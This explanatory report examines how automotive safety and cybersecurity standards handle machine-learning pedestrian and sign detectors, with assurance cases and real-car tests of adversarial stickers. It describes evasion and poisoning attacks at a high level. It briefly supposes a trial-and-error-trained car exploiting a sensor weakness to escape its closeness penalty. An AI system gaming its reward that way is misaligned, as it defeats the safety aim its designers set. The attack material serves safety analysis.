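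*Readable code.* Part 6 includes walk-throughs and inspections, in which people read a program to look for mistakes. It also has design principles that make programs easier to read, such as not using one variable name for two things. A file of weights has no variable names to check. Software that explains a network's decisions may help, for example by highlighting the parts of a picture that influenced the answer. But Salay and Czarnecki warn that some tools give the reasons a person might give, not the network's actual reasons. An explanation that mentions a pedestrian's legs and arms is worthless as evidence if the network reacted to the zebra crossing.

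*Meaningful coverage tests.* Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have run. Take the rule "if there is an obstacle and the car is moving, brake". The strictest measure in Part 6 requires testers to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. The measure therefore shows when nobody has tested a stationary car.

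A typical image network runs the same calculations for every picture. Testing it on one photograph of an empty road may therefore execute nearly all of the code without showing how the network handles pedestrians. Researchers have proposed substitutes for code coverage, such as the share of the network's units that the tests activate. Two safety experts interviewed for *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) considered it more important to test how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input.

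Software tools can also be a problem. Part 8 requires developers to evaluate whether their tools could introduce dangerous errors. Schildbach notes that developers of automated vehicles often rely on open-source tools and libraries that were not developed to ISO 26262.

### How much of the standard still applies?

Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure the mismatch in two early studies of the 2011 edition, the first with Rodrigo Queiroz. ISO's list of the main changes in the 2018 edition includes guidance on model-based development and software safety analysis but nothing on machine learning, so most of the studies' objections probably still hold.

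The earlier study, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, identifies five areas where machine learning conflicts with the standard: hazards, faults, prescribed techniques, the use of training sets instead of specifications, and the use of end-to-end networks. It recommends that the standard not encourage end-to-end networks.

New hazards can arise even if nothing malfunctions. Drivers who rely on automatic steering may stop watching the road and eventually lose the skill to intervene. The study recommends widening the definition of a hazard to include such effects. Other hazards are unusual but fit the existing definition. Suppose developers train a car by trial and error and penalise it for driving too close to others. The car might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. Engineers can trace this hazard to a fault in the reward.

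Faults can also lie in the training data, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network, and developers need special tools to find them. But the resulting failure is the same as for most software, a wrong output for some input, so existing methods of failure analysis still work.

For the fifth area, the three researchers reviewed 75 software techniques in Part 6. Of these, 34 concern single units, the level at which they assumed a network would be used. They judged whether each of the 34 applies directly, needs adapting or doesn't apply. About 40% didn't apply, because they only make sense for written code. Fault injection is among those that can still be used, since testers can break connections in a network or change its weights at random.

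Other researchers have read these results more favourably. According to Henriksson and colleagues, 27 of the 34 unit techniques are highly recommended for ASIL D, and seven of these need adapting. They also argue that rules like initialising variables are meant to make a unit easier to understand, which is still a valid aim for machine learning. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, say that developers can use or adapt 70% of the highly recommended unit techniques. They add that Salay and his co-authors did not examine how well these techniques catch the new kinds of failure. This is a serious limitation of all the counts, because a technique can apply to a network and still find few of its mistakes.

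The 2018 report by Salay and Czarnecki counts 83 methods, apparently because it includes eight coding guidelines that the earlier study left out. They calculated what share of the verification and testing methods would still apply under different conditions, counting highly recommended methods twice. If a component has no specification but people can understand how it works, about half of each kind still apply. If it has a specification but nobody can understand how it works, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods, such as inspections, do.

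The paper gives no figure for components with both problems, although a neural pedestrian detector usually has both. A method that applies despite both problems must also apply despite each one alone, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can apply to such a component.

Salay and Czarnecki also examined the requirements of Part 6 one by one. They discuss only those that machine learning affects, so the table doesn't show what share of Part 6 is sound.

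| Assessment by Salay and Czarnecki | Number of requirements | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Applies, in some cases with changes or only if people can interpret the model | 7 | Checking the safety requirements, detecting errors, handling errors, notation for designs, unit tests, the test environment, verifying the design |
| Applies in part | 3 | Specifying safety requirements, describing software units, deriving test cases |
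| Does not apply directly, but other measures can serve the same purpose | 1 | Code coverage |
| Mostly or entirely inapplicable | 3 | Choice of programming language, coding guidelines, design principles for source code |

Salay and Czarnecki propose 12 additional requirements. Developers would have to check their data against written data requirements, for example, and justify using a model that is harder to interpret than necessary. They would also have to find out why a model passed a test, because a detector might recognise the pedestrians in its test pictures only because they are all standing on zebra crossings. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that many of these proposals depend on unfinished research.

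Swedish industry experts reached a similar overall view. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), which draws on a series of workshops with them, reports that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature" of deep neural networks. The workshops are evidence of what practitioners struggled with at the time, but they cover only one country's car industry.

### The case for keeping the standard

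Radlak and colleagues, most of whom worked for the safety consultancy exida, argue that the industry should fit machine learning into ISO 26262 instead of starting again. Engineers already know the process, and a neural network has to work with conventional software and hardware that follow it. A carmaker may also leave out a prescribed step if it can justify doing so. Data requirements and labelling rules could go into documents that ISO 26262 already requires. This makes the work easier to organise, but it doesn't give an assessor a way to verify the network.

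Another approach avoids most of the verification problem by not relying on the network to meet the safety requirement. Part 6's strict rules apply only to functions whose failure could violate a safety requirement. If a small conventional program can guarantee the requirement by itself, developers can apply ISO 26262 in full to that program and use the network to improve the system's performance. Borg and colleagues recommend such designs, called "safety cages".

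Engineers could guard against braking without cause by adding a limiter that never lets the emergency brake take more than 20 km/h off the car's speed. Its only inputs would be the car's speed and the time braking began, so they could specify it completely, inspect its code and test every branch. By Sini and Violante's thresholds, a collision with the car behind would be too slow to count as dangerous. The network could then misclassify a shadow as a pedestrian without violating the safety goal. But the limiter would also restrict necessary braking, so a car travelling at 50 km/h would still be going 30 km/h when it reached a real pedestrian.

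The limiter also needs protection from the network. If both run on the same computer, all the software on it has to meet the highest ASIL assigned to any part of it, unless engineers prevent the network from overwriting the limiter's memory or using up its computing time. A second network would be a poor substitute for a conventional program, because two networks trained on similar pictures may miss the same pedestrian and so would hardly count as independent.

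A conventional monitor can guard against a failure to brake if the developers can replace "pedestrian" with something easier to specify. Salay and Czarnecki contrast a requirement to detect all pedestrians within ten metres with one to detect all obstacles in that range. An ordinary program can detect all obstacles using radar or laser sensors, and this includes every pedestrian. A slow shuttle on a factory site could stop for anything in its path, however its network classified the object. Salay and Czarnecki want developers to check for such a solution before they use machine learning.

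On a public road, this solution can conflict with the other safety goal. Suppose the network misses 1% of pedestrians, a conventional radar program misses 5%, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either detects something, it misses one pedestrian in 2,000, but it also brakes whenever either gives a false alarm. If it brakes only when both detect something, false alarms become rare, but it misses almost 6% of pedestrians.

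No conventional monitor exists when the safe action depends on what the object is. An obstacle detector registers both a child at the kerb and a litter bin as objects beside the road, but a careful driver slows down only for the child, who might run into the street. Similarly, a car that can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles has to identify which is a person.

Salay and Czarnecki describe a compromise for such cases. When the network is unsure, a simple rule takes over and treats every object less than eight feet tall as a pedestrian. The car then occasionally slows down for a litter bin. The compromise depends on the network being unsure when it is wrong, but confidence scores are least reliable for unusual inputs.

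*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian emergency braking system, built in a simulator, that combines a learned detector with a check for images unlike the detector's training data. Such a check can reject unusual inputs, but it won't flag a missed pedestrian in an ordinary street scene.

A monitor also needs a safe response when it finds an error. In an ordinary car, it can switch off the emergency braking function and warn the driver, who is still in charge. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 was written mainly for functions that can be switched off in this way. A driverless car on a highway has to keep driving, or at least find a place to stop, so it must still recognise what is around it.

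## How have vehicle safety standards been extended to learned components?

ISO 26262 leaves out accidents in which a learned detector works as designed but fails to detect a pedestrian. Two other ISO documents address them. ISO 21448 (2022) covers inadequate performance in any technology, and ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI.

### ISO 21448 and harm without a fault

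Engineers who follow ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, look for functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in a system's specification or performance. These weaknesses cause harm only under certain circumstances, which the standard calls triggering conditions. For example, a pedestrian detector may rely too much on the contrast between a person's legs and the road. This weakness goes unnoticed until the car drives towards a low sun on a wet street, where the contrast disappears.

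Borg and colleagues, working from a draft of the standard, describe the process as a loop. Engineers specify the function, analyse its risks and identify triggering conditions. If a risk is too high, they change the function, perhaps by adding a second sensor or switching the brake off in bad light, and repeat the analysis. They then test the system in two ways. Verification covers known hazardous scenarios, such as the low sun, which they can recreate on a test track. Validation is a search for unknown ones, for instance by driving long distances in ordinary traffic. If a test car brakes for a pedestrian on a poster, posters become a known scenario that the engineers have to deal with.

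Engineers cannot list unknown scenarios, so they have to estimate how often these lead to danger. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), ISO 21448 requires quantitative acceptance criteria for each safety goal and validation targets. Suppose the criterion is at most one needless emergency braking per million kilometres. If such events happen at random, test cars would have to drive about three million kilometres without one to show this with 95% confidence. A supplier that then retrains the detector may have to repeat much of the driving.

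ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who reads messages because the car usually brakes by itself. It explicitly excludes deliberate attacks.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related electronics with AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. According to its introduction, it adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for its functional insufficiencies. Ward (2024), in *Developments in ISO 26262*, divides the causes of unsafe behaviour similarly and adds malicious action, which the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 covers.

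| Why the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian | Main document |
|---|---|
| A programming error in the brake controller | ISO 26262 |
| A faulty memory chip that changes the detector's weights | ISO 26262, as adapted by ISO/PAS 8800 |
| A detector that doesn't recognise people against a low sun | ISO 21448, as extended by ISO/PAS 8800 |
| An attacker who tampered with the training pictures | ISO/SAE 21434 |

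ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on the system's awareness of its surroundings. An engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance therefore falls outside ISO 21448 but within ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) covers a similar case, a learned model that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. Because the system has no complex sensors, the study uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

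A carmaker analyzes and rates hazards under the other standards. ISO/PAS 8800, which doesn't cover hazard analysis, applies when some of the resulting safety requirements fall to an AI system. The AI may perform the function itself or only safeguard it, as when one network checks another.

According to the introduction, AI applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast to set detailed requirements that would keep the remaining risk acceptably low. The document therefore focuses on principles for building an assurance argument for each project, and does not specify, for example, a maximum miss rate for pedestrians.

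### The AI safety life cycle

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 as an iterative process based on the V-model that ISO 26262 also uses. Iteration matters more for neural networks than for ordinary software because developers can't predict exactly what a network will learn. A team that finds its detector performs poorly at dusk may have to revisit the training data, retrain the detector and test it again.

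The first difficulty is turning a requirement for the car into one for the detector. Suppose the car has to stop for any pedestrian in its path at speeds up to 50 km/h. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* warns that the link between such a requirement and specific ones for a model isn't always obvious. ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving them from several sources:

- the functional requirements and the safety requirements that fall to the AI system
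- a definition of the possible inputs, such as pedestrians of any height, in daylight or rain, up to 80 metres away
- safety-related properties of AI, such as robustness
- safety analyses of the AI system
- weaknesses that come to light while the system is in use

The result could be a rule that the detector must find a pedestrian in at least 99% of pictures taken within 40 metres.

The clause on data runs to about 15 pages and sets out a separate life cycle for datasets, from requirements and design to verification, validation and maintenance. Its longest part covers their safety analysis. For the pedestrian detector, a team might look for flaws in the dataset that could lead to dangerous errors, such as too few pictures of children or missing labels for people half hidden by parked cars. In November 2024, Ullrich and colleagues criticised automotive AI standards for lagging behind general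 AI standards on data and the life cycle. ISO/PAS 8800, published a month later, covers both at length.

The ISO draft of August 2024 lists possible design measures in an annex, including redundant components, checks for inputs unlike the training data, and confidence calibration. The annex is informative, so a carmaker can choose other measures. A calibrated detector that reports 90% confidence is right about nine times out of ten, so the car can use the figure to decide when to slow down.

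Testing starts with the learned component and continues with the whole AI system. The specification has sections on simulated and physical tests and on evaluating "safety-related performance", which differs from average accuracy. Missing a pedestrian 15 metres ahead is much worse than missing one 80 metres away, but average accuracy counts each as one error. A separate clause covers safety analysis, where the team looks for the causes of errors, partly by studying test results.

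The evidence goes into the assurance argument. One section covers the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and an annex gives an example structure. In the 2024 draft, this example includes "assurance claim points", places where developers justify an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. For example, if the argument used a test result of 99% to support a claim about real streets, the team would have to explain why its test pictures represent those streets.

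After the car goes on sale, the carmaker collects data from the road, evaluates new risks and periodically re-examines the safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800 covers retraining together with revalidation, renewed approval and redeployment, so it seems an updated detector can't rely on the old approval.

Another annex is ISO's own seven-page gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, comparable to the reviews by Salay and Czarnecki. The draft version covers system development (Part 4) and software development (Part 6). A further annex shows how to identify software units within a neural network, which matters because many of Part 6's methods apply to single units.

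### When one cause spoils five frames

A car doesn't judge a pedestrian by one picture. Suppose its camera takes ten pictures, or frames, per second and the brake reacts too late if the detector misses a pedestrian in five frames in a row. The detector misses 1% of frames. If these errors are independent, the chance of missing five particular frames in a row is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻¹⁰,

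or one in ten billion. But if something like a low sun causes the first miss, it will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. If one cause always spoils all five frames together, the chance is 1%, a hundred million times higher.

| Chance of another miss straight after a miss | Chance of missing all five frames |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 1,600 |
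| 90% | 1 in 152 |
| 100% (one cause spoils all five) | 1 in 100 |

The detector misses 1% of frames on average in every row, so a test on unrelated photographs couldn't tell these cases apart. The first row is the least realistic. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes detections at nearby moments as "highly correlated", although the usual tracking models assume they are independent.

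Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team would first need a better requirement. The specification has sections on limiting dangerous outputs and on choosing metrics and thresholds, and a useful threshold here would limit runs of misses, not single ones. For example, the detector could be allowed a run of five misses in at most one encounter in 10,000. The team would then need several kinds of evidence:

- a safety analysis of what could spoil several frames at once, such as a low sun, a dirty lens or an unusual coat
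- a dataset with complete video sequences of these conditions
- test results for each condition separately, including how often misses follow one another
- a justification in the assurance argument for any claim that errors are independent
- data from cars in use that would reveal causes the team had overlooked

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 10,000 has such a run, the team would need about 30,000 independent encounters without one. A million frames wouldn't be enough if they came from only 1,000 encounters.

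*The missing link* (2021) proposes a way to structure this part of the argument. Engineers first define the pattern of frame errors that makes the car dangerous. For each condition, they then write a formula that links how often single errors occur to how often the pattern occurs. The formula for rain can differ from the one for clear weather because raindrops may disturb many frames in a row. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies this method to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software loses the vehicle after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash.

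Assuming that errors are independent can also make a weak detector look good enough. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives requirements for a system that warns pilots when their aircraft approaches a no-entry sign on the ground. The system examines 12 images and confirms the sign if it appears in at least six. The target allows it to miss a sign at most twice in 10,000 taxi operations. If the errors are independent, a detector that misses the sign in 10% of images meets this target, with about one failure in 20,000 operations. But if fog hid the sign in all 12 images on 1% of approaches, the system would fail at least 50 times as often as the target allows.

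Pai also calculates that checking the detector's error rate closely enough requires at least 26,393 independent samples. Successive frames of the same sign wouldn't count as independent, so the developers would need far more images than that or a very large number of signs.

### SMIRK, a public assurance case from 2022

Carmakers rarely publish their assurance arguments, but Borg and colleagues published a complete one for the learned component of SMIRK, their simulated emergency brake. They followed the draft of ISO 21448 for the whole system and used AMLAS, a method from the University of York, for the learned component. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence, from data requirements to a log of erroneous behaviour. They limited the conditions to clear daylight, a country road without other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and no more than one pedestrian, who had to be upright.

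SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, the detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera picture. If it finds one, a second network called an autoencoder compresses the relevant part of the picture and tries to reconstruct it. Autoencoders are bad at reconstructing things that weren't in their training data, so SMIRK treats a large error as a sign that the object is unfamiliar. Simple rules also reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the object passes all these checks.

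The team generated 4,928 simulated scenes with eight human figures and 100 scenes with simple shapes such as cones. They developed the detector with three of the figures, a woman and two men in casual or business clothes. Engineers who had not worked on the detector ran the final test, which used three other figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
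|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences within 80 m with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but this is doubtful for the last one. It allows the detector to miss the pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. They compare the measured 2.3% with a limit of 3% and don't explain the change. Under the original limit, the system with the autoencoder would have failed.

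The detector's errors were also correlated. The detector alone missed the pedestrian in about 0.13% of frames. If these misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more, but about 70 times as many did. This is probably partly because people are hard to recognise while they enter or leave the picture, which takes several frames. The detector missed 165 of the 1,031 pedestrians who touched the edge of the picture, and only 210 pedestrians overall within 80 metres.

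The autoencoder rejected all the simple shapes, which the detector alone had sometimes mistaken for people. But it increased the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972, and all the additional misses were within 50 metres. About 92% of them involved the construction worker, perhaps because nobody in the training data wore work clothes. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one mistake by the autoencoder can cause consecutive misses.

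Finally, the team tested the whole system in 25 driving scenarios with pedestrians. They chose these from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of values, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 58 km/h, and the car hit the pedestrian at almost full speed. A better detector wouldn't have helped, because the detector had already reacted to the first possible frame. In 13 scenarios with simple shapes instead of pedestrians, SMIRK never braked.

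These numbers are for an artificial world that contains only what the developers put in it. A real street has posters, statues and reflections that could cause false alarms, and Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also report that industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names on anything that might suggest liability. This may help explain why so few public assurance cases exist.

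### Applications and critiques of ISO/PAS 8800

An early example is *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components*, which the British standards body BSI published in January 2025. It applies the specification to a learned object detector and includes the documents that verification and validation should produce. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, works through a similar life cycle for a system that detects people in an industrial setting, so the process seems useful beyond cars, for instance for a driverless forklift.

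ISO is preparing its own examples. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists a technical report, TR 25016, on which work began in June 2026. Examples matter more for ISO/PAS 8800 than for most standards because it leaves so many decisions to each project.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor called FAME as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. Engineers write formal rules derived from the safety goals, and the monitor checks the AI's behaviour against them while the car is driving and puts the car into a safe state if it detects a violation. The rules can require that a tracked object not vanish from one frame to the next, but they cannot recognise a pedestrian the detector never saw. The safety cages proposed for ISO 26262 also rely on conventional software and have the same weakness.

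*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The study argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves under certain conditions but can ask the driver to take over. For example, a carmaker might want its system to cause no more pedestrian deaths per kilometre than human drivers do. To derive a maximum miss rate per frame from that target, it would need to know how often people step into the road, how misses cluster and how many collisions the brakes can still prevent. ISO/PAS 8800 deliberately leaves hazard analysis to other documents, but the objection still applies if those documents don't provide the numbers either.

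Language models in cars raise other problems, and *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) looks at two of them, value alignment (whether a model pursues the aims that people intend) and latency (the delay before it answers). ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, and the study finds that the solutions in it and in ISO 21448 are incomplete. Alignment is hard for a carmaker to assess because it depends largely on how another company trained the model. The carmaker can restrict what the model controls, but it needs information from the supplier to judge what the model might do. Latency matters because a car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres during each second it waits for an answer.

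ISO now plans to replace the specification with a series of standards. In March 2026, it received a proposal for a full International Standard on general requirements, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026). That month, it also abandoned a plan to publish the general requirements as another publicly available specification, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026). The full standard will probably take longer. Later parts of the series would add requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning.

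### The general report and the specification for automated driving

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers functional safety and AI in all industries. It classifies an AI system by usage level, which depends on what the AI does, and by technology class, which depends partly on how well existing safety standards apply to it. In Class I, an existing standard is sufficient, so a carmaker could use ISO 26262 without the additional methods in ISO/PAS 8800 for a simple model whose behaviour engineers can specify and check completely.

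ISO/PAS 8800 borrows ideas from TR 5469, including its approach to redundancy and to simulated and physical tests, but doesn't use its classes directly. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, so it would be more useful in contracts because it may contain requirements.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers a complete automated driving system, and the pedestrian detector is one part of it. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems. Developers can use TS 5083 to guide the hazard analysis that produces safety requirements for the detector, and ISO/PAS 8800 to help show that the detector meets them.

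### The third edition of ISO 26262

ISO 26262 itself is under revision, but the text is still at an early stage. DIN's *Road vehicles* lists Part 6, on software, as a working draft in a project that began in October 2024. ISO lists a second working draft of Part 7, on production and operation, and the comment period has closed.

Forecasts for the publication of the new edition of ISO 26262 have moved back. In January 2024, Ward expected it in the last quarter of 2027. An early forecast from the certification company UL, *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, also gave 2027. In July 2026, the training company Omnex predicted the second quarter of 2028. According to Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update*, national bodies will receive the draft to vote on at the end of 2027. That leaves about half a year for the vote, corrections and final approval, so a further delay wouldn't be surprising.

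It is less clear what the new edition will contain on machine learning. UL expected the committee to adapt Part 6 to machine learning, extend an annex on configuration and add guidelines for training data. These changes would address some of the objections to Part 6. But Omnex still listed machine learning validation, including training data and changes in a network's behaviour over time, among the gaps the committees should close. Part 6 had received about 300 comments, more than any other part.

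The working draft of Part 7 still excludes nominal performance, so ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 would still cover cases where a system misses a pedestrian without malfunctioning. ISO 21448 is under revision too, but Omnex doesn't expect a draft for voting until the end of 2028.

The working draft also exempts systems that are already in production or under development when the new edition appears. A carmaker that starts developing an emergency brake in 2027 could therefore keep using the 2018 edition for it, and use the gap analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 to identify the parts that don't fit a neural network.

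## Which standards apply when someone attacks a vehicle's learned component?

Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign, and a car's camera system no longer recognises it. NIST's taxonomy classifies this as evasion. Every chip and program works as designed, and nobody has entered the car's network. The case therefore falls between functional safety, which deals with malfunctions, and traditional vehicle cybersecurity, which focuses on keeping intruders out of the electronics.

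### One missed sign and four standards

ISO 26262 doesn't cover a road sign altered to fool a car, because nothing in the car has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers inadequate performance without a fault, such as misreading a sign bleached by the sun, but it excludes deliberate attacks.

ISO/PAS 8800 is less clear about whether it covers attacks. According to ISO, its scope is the risk from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in a vehicle's AI. A missed stop sign is an insufficient output whatever caused it, but the scope doesn't mention attacks. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) write in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that the specification directly addresses a lack of robustness through measures such as redundancy and robustness tests. A carmaker could therefore test its sign detector against adversarial stickers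 under ISO/PAS 8800, or it could leave all attacks to ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard.

ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks but is not specifically about machine learning. Pavlitska and colleagues checked whether several standards cover five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, inefficiency, a lack of explainability, implausible outputs and a lack of robustness. They found that ISO/SAE 21434 covers only the lack of robustness, and ISO 26262 covers none of the five.

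Dividing the work by intention is as awkward here as in SEI's people-counter example. When a sticker on a stop sign makes a detector fail, the failure falls under ISO 21448 if a teenager put a band's sticker there, but under ISO/SAE 21434 if somebody designed the sticker to fool the detector.

### How ISO/SAE 21434 assesses a threat

The core of ISO/SAE 21434 is a threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) lists its activities, which a carmaker could apply to the stop sign as follows:

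| Activity | Possible result for an altered stop sign |
|---|---|
| Asset identification | The sign detector's output, whose integrity needs protection |
| Threat scenario identification | Somebody alters a stop sign so that the detector misses it |
| Impact rating | Severe, if the car could drive into crossing traffic |
| Attack path analysis | The attacker obtains a pattern, prints it and sticks it on the sign |
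| Attack feasibility rating | High, medium, low or very low for each path |
| Risk value determination | A whole number from 1 to 5, based on impact and feasibility |
| Risk treatment decision | Avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk |

The impact rating has four levels, from negligible to severe. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), engineers derive the safety impact rating from ISO 26262. The rating depends on what the car does with the sign. If the car only shows the driver a stop symbol, the driver can still see the real sign and brake, but a driverless car has nobody to correct the mistake.

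Nobody has good figures for how often attacks occur, so ISO/SAE 21434 replaces the exposure rating used in ISO 26262 with a feasibility rating. Engineers base this rating on how difficult an attack would be. If several attack paths lead to the same result, they can use the highest feasibility rating.

A carmaker can also decide to accept a risk. If this decision depends on an assumption, the carmaker has to record its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can then monitor. For example, it might assume that road authorities replace damaged signs within days. That assumption would be weak here, because people can still read the sign and may see no reason to report a few stickers.

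### Why the feasibility ratings suit stickers badly

ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't prescribe a way to rate how feasible an attack is, but an annex gives three examples. One adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the component, opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs. Another uses part of CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The third depends only on whether the attack comes over a network, from nearby, or through local or physical access.

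Under the points method, a lower total means an easier attack and so a higher feasibility rating. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) gives 8 points, which counts as high feasibility, to an attack on a lane-keeping system in which the attacker needs no knowledge of how the vehicle works. Requiring that knowledge would add 13 points and lower the rating by two levels, to low.

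For the sticker, the total depends on whose effort the carmaker counts. A research team might need several experts and months of work to design a pattern, but if the team publishes it, anyone with a printer can use it immediately. Publication could therefore raise the feasibility from low to high without any change to the car. A rating from the development phase would then be wrong for every car already on the road.

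The method based on the type of access has a different problem. It rates remote attacks as more feasible than close ones, which makes sense for breaking into a car's computer, because an attack over the internet can affect thousands of cars while plugging in a device affects only one. But a sticker on a sign requires physical access only to the sign, and it can affect every car with the same detector that drives past.

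The risk value may also fail to separate attacks that differ a great deal. One example formula in the standard is

R = 1 + I × F,

where I and F are numbers for impact and feasibility. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack* finds that five different attacks on the lane-keeping system all get the maximum value of 5 under the standard's risk matrix, because each combines a severe impact with high feasibility. One of the five is designed to avoid detection, while another simply floods the system with messages. The study proposes an additional factor for how well an attack escapes detection. That would be useful for signs too, since a blinded camera may trigger a warning but a detector that overlooks a sign has nothing to report.

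Much still depends on judgement. Pavlitska and colleagues assign medium feasibility to an attack in which a sticker makes a network mistake another vehicle for empty road, because the attacker has to get close. They assign high feasibility to poisoning training data, citing "easy injection". That rating seems too high for a carmaker that records its own images.

Published attacks are also difficult to compare. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 42 security papers on autonomous vehicle cameras and found that assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do differ between papers. They therefore used ISO/SAE 21434 to rate the attacks by common criteria.

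### What happened in tests on real cars

None of these rating methods accounts for how often an attack works. Researchers have measured this for road signs, first on their own models and later on commercial cars.

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues published RP2, one of the best-known early attacks. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie et al., 2024) gives its reported success rate as 63.5% against the model it was designed for, but only 18.9% against other models. The second figure is more relevant to commercial cars, because their makers keep their models secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, in which altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions.

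Later tests also covered only one car model each, so they couldn't show whether the problem was general. In a larger study presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, Wang and colleagues tested four cars from the model years 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They chose the three published attacks that had worked on unfamiliar models in the physical world, and made two versions of each to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign from the car. The team drove towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, and repeated every test three times. An attack counted as successful if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

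| Car and sign | Attack versions tested | Versions that worked | Car remembers a sign it no longer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One of the three attacks had worked on an unnamed commercial car in its original test but failed on all four cars here. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the maker of Car 2 and didn't publish the car's model.

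The result is bad for Car 2, but it doesn't show that the other cars are secure. An attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. The researchers also used existing attacks without adapting them to the cars, which a determined attacker might do. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts every car from five brands, but for four of those brands the team tested only one model, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

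Wang and colleagues think the success rate is low partly because many cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign at each, it succeeds on only 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). The true figure would probably be higher, since a car that misses a sign at one moment tends to miss it at the next.

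When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results on this basis, the success rates of some attacks fell from the reported 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model completely. But memory can't explain all the differences between the cars, since Car 1 resisted every attack without it and Car 2, the only car to fail, had it.

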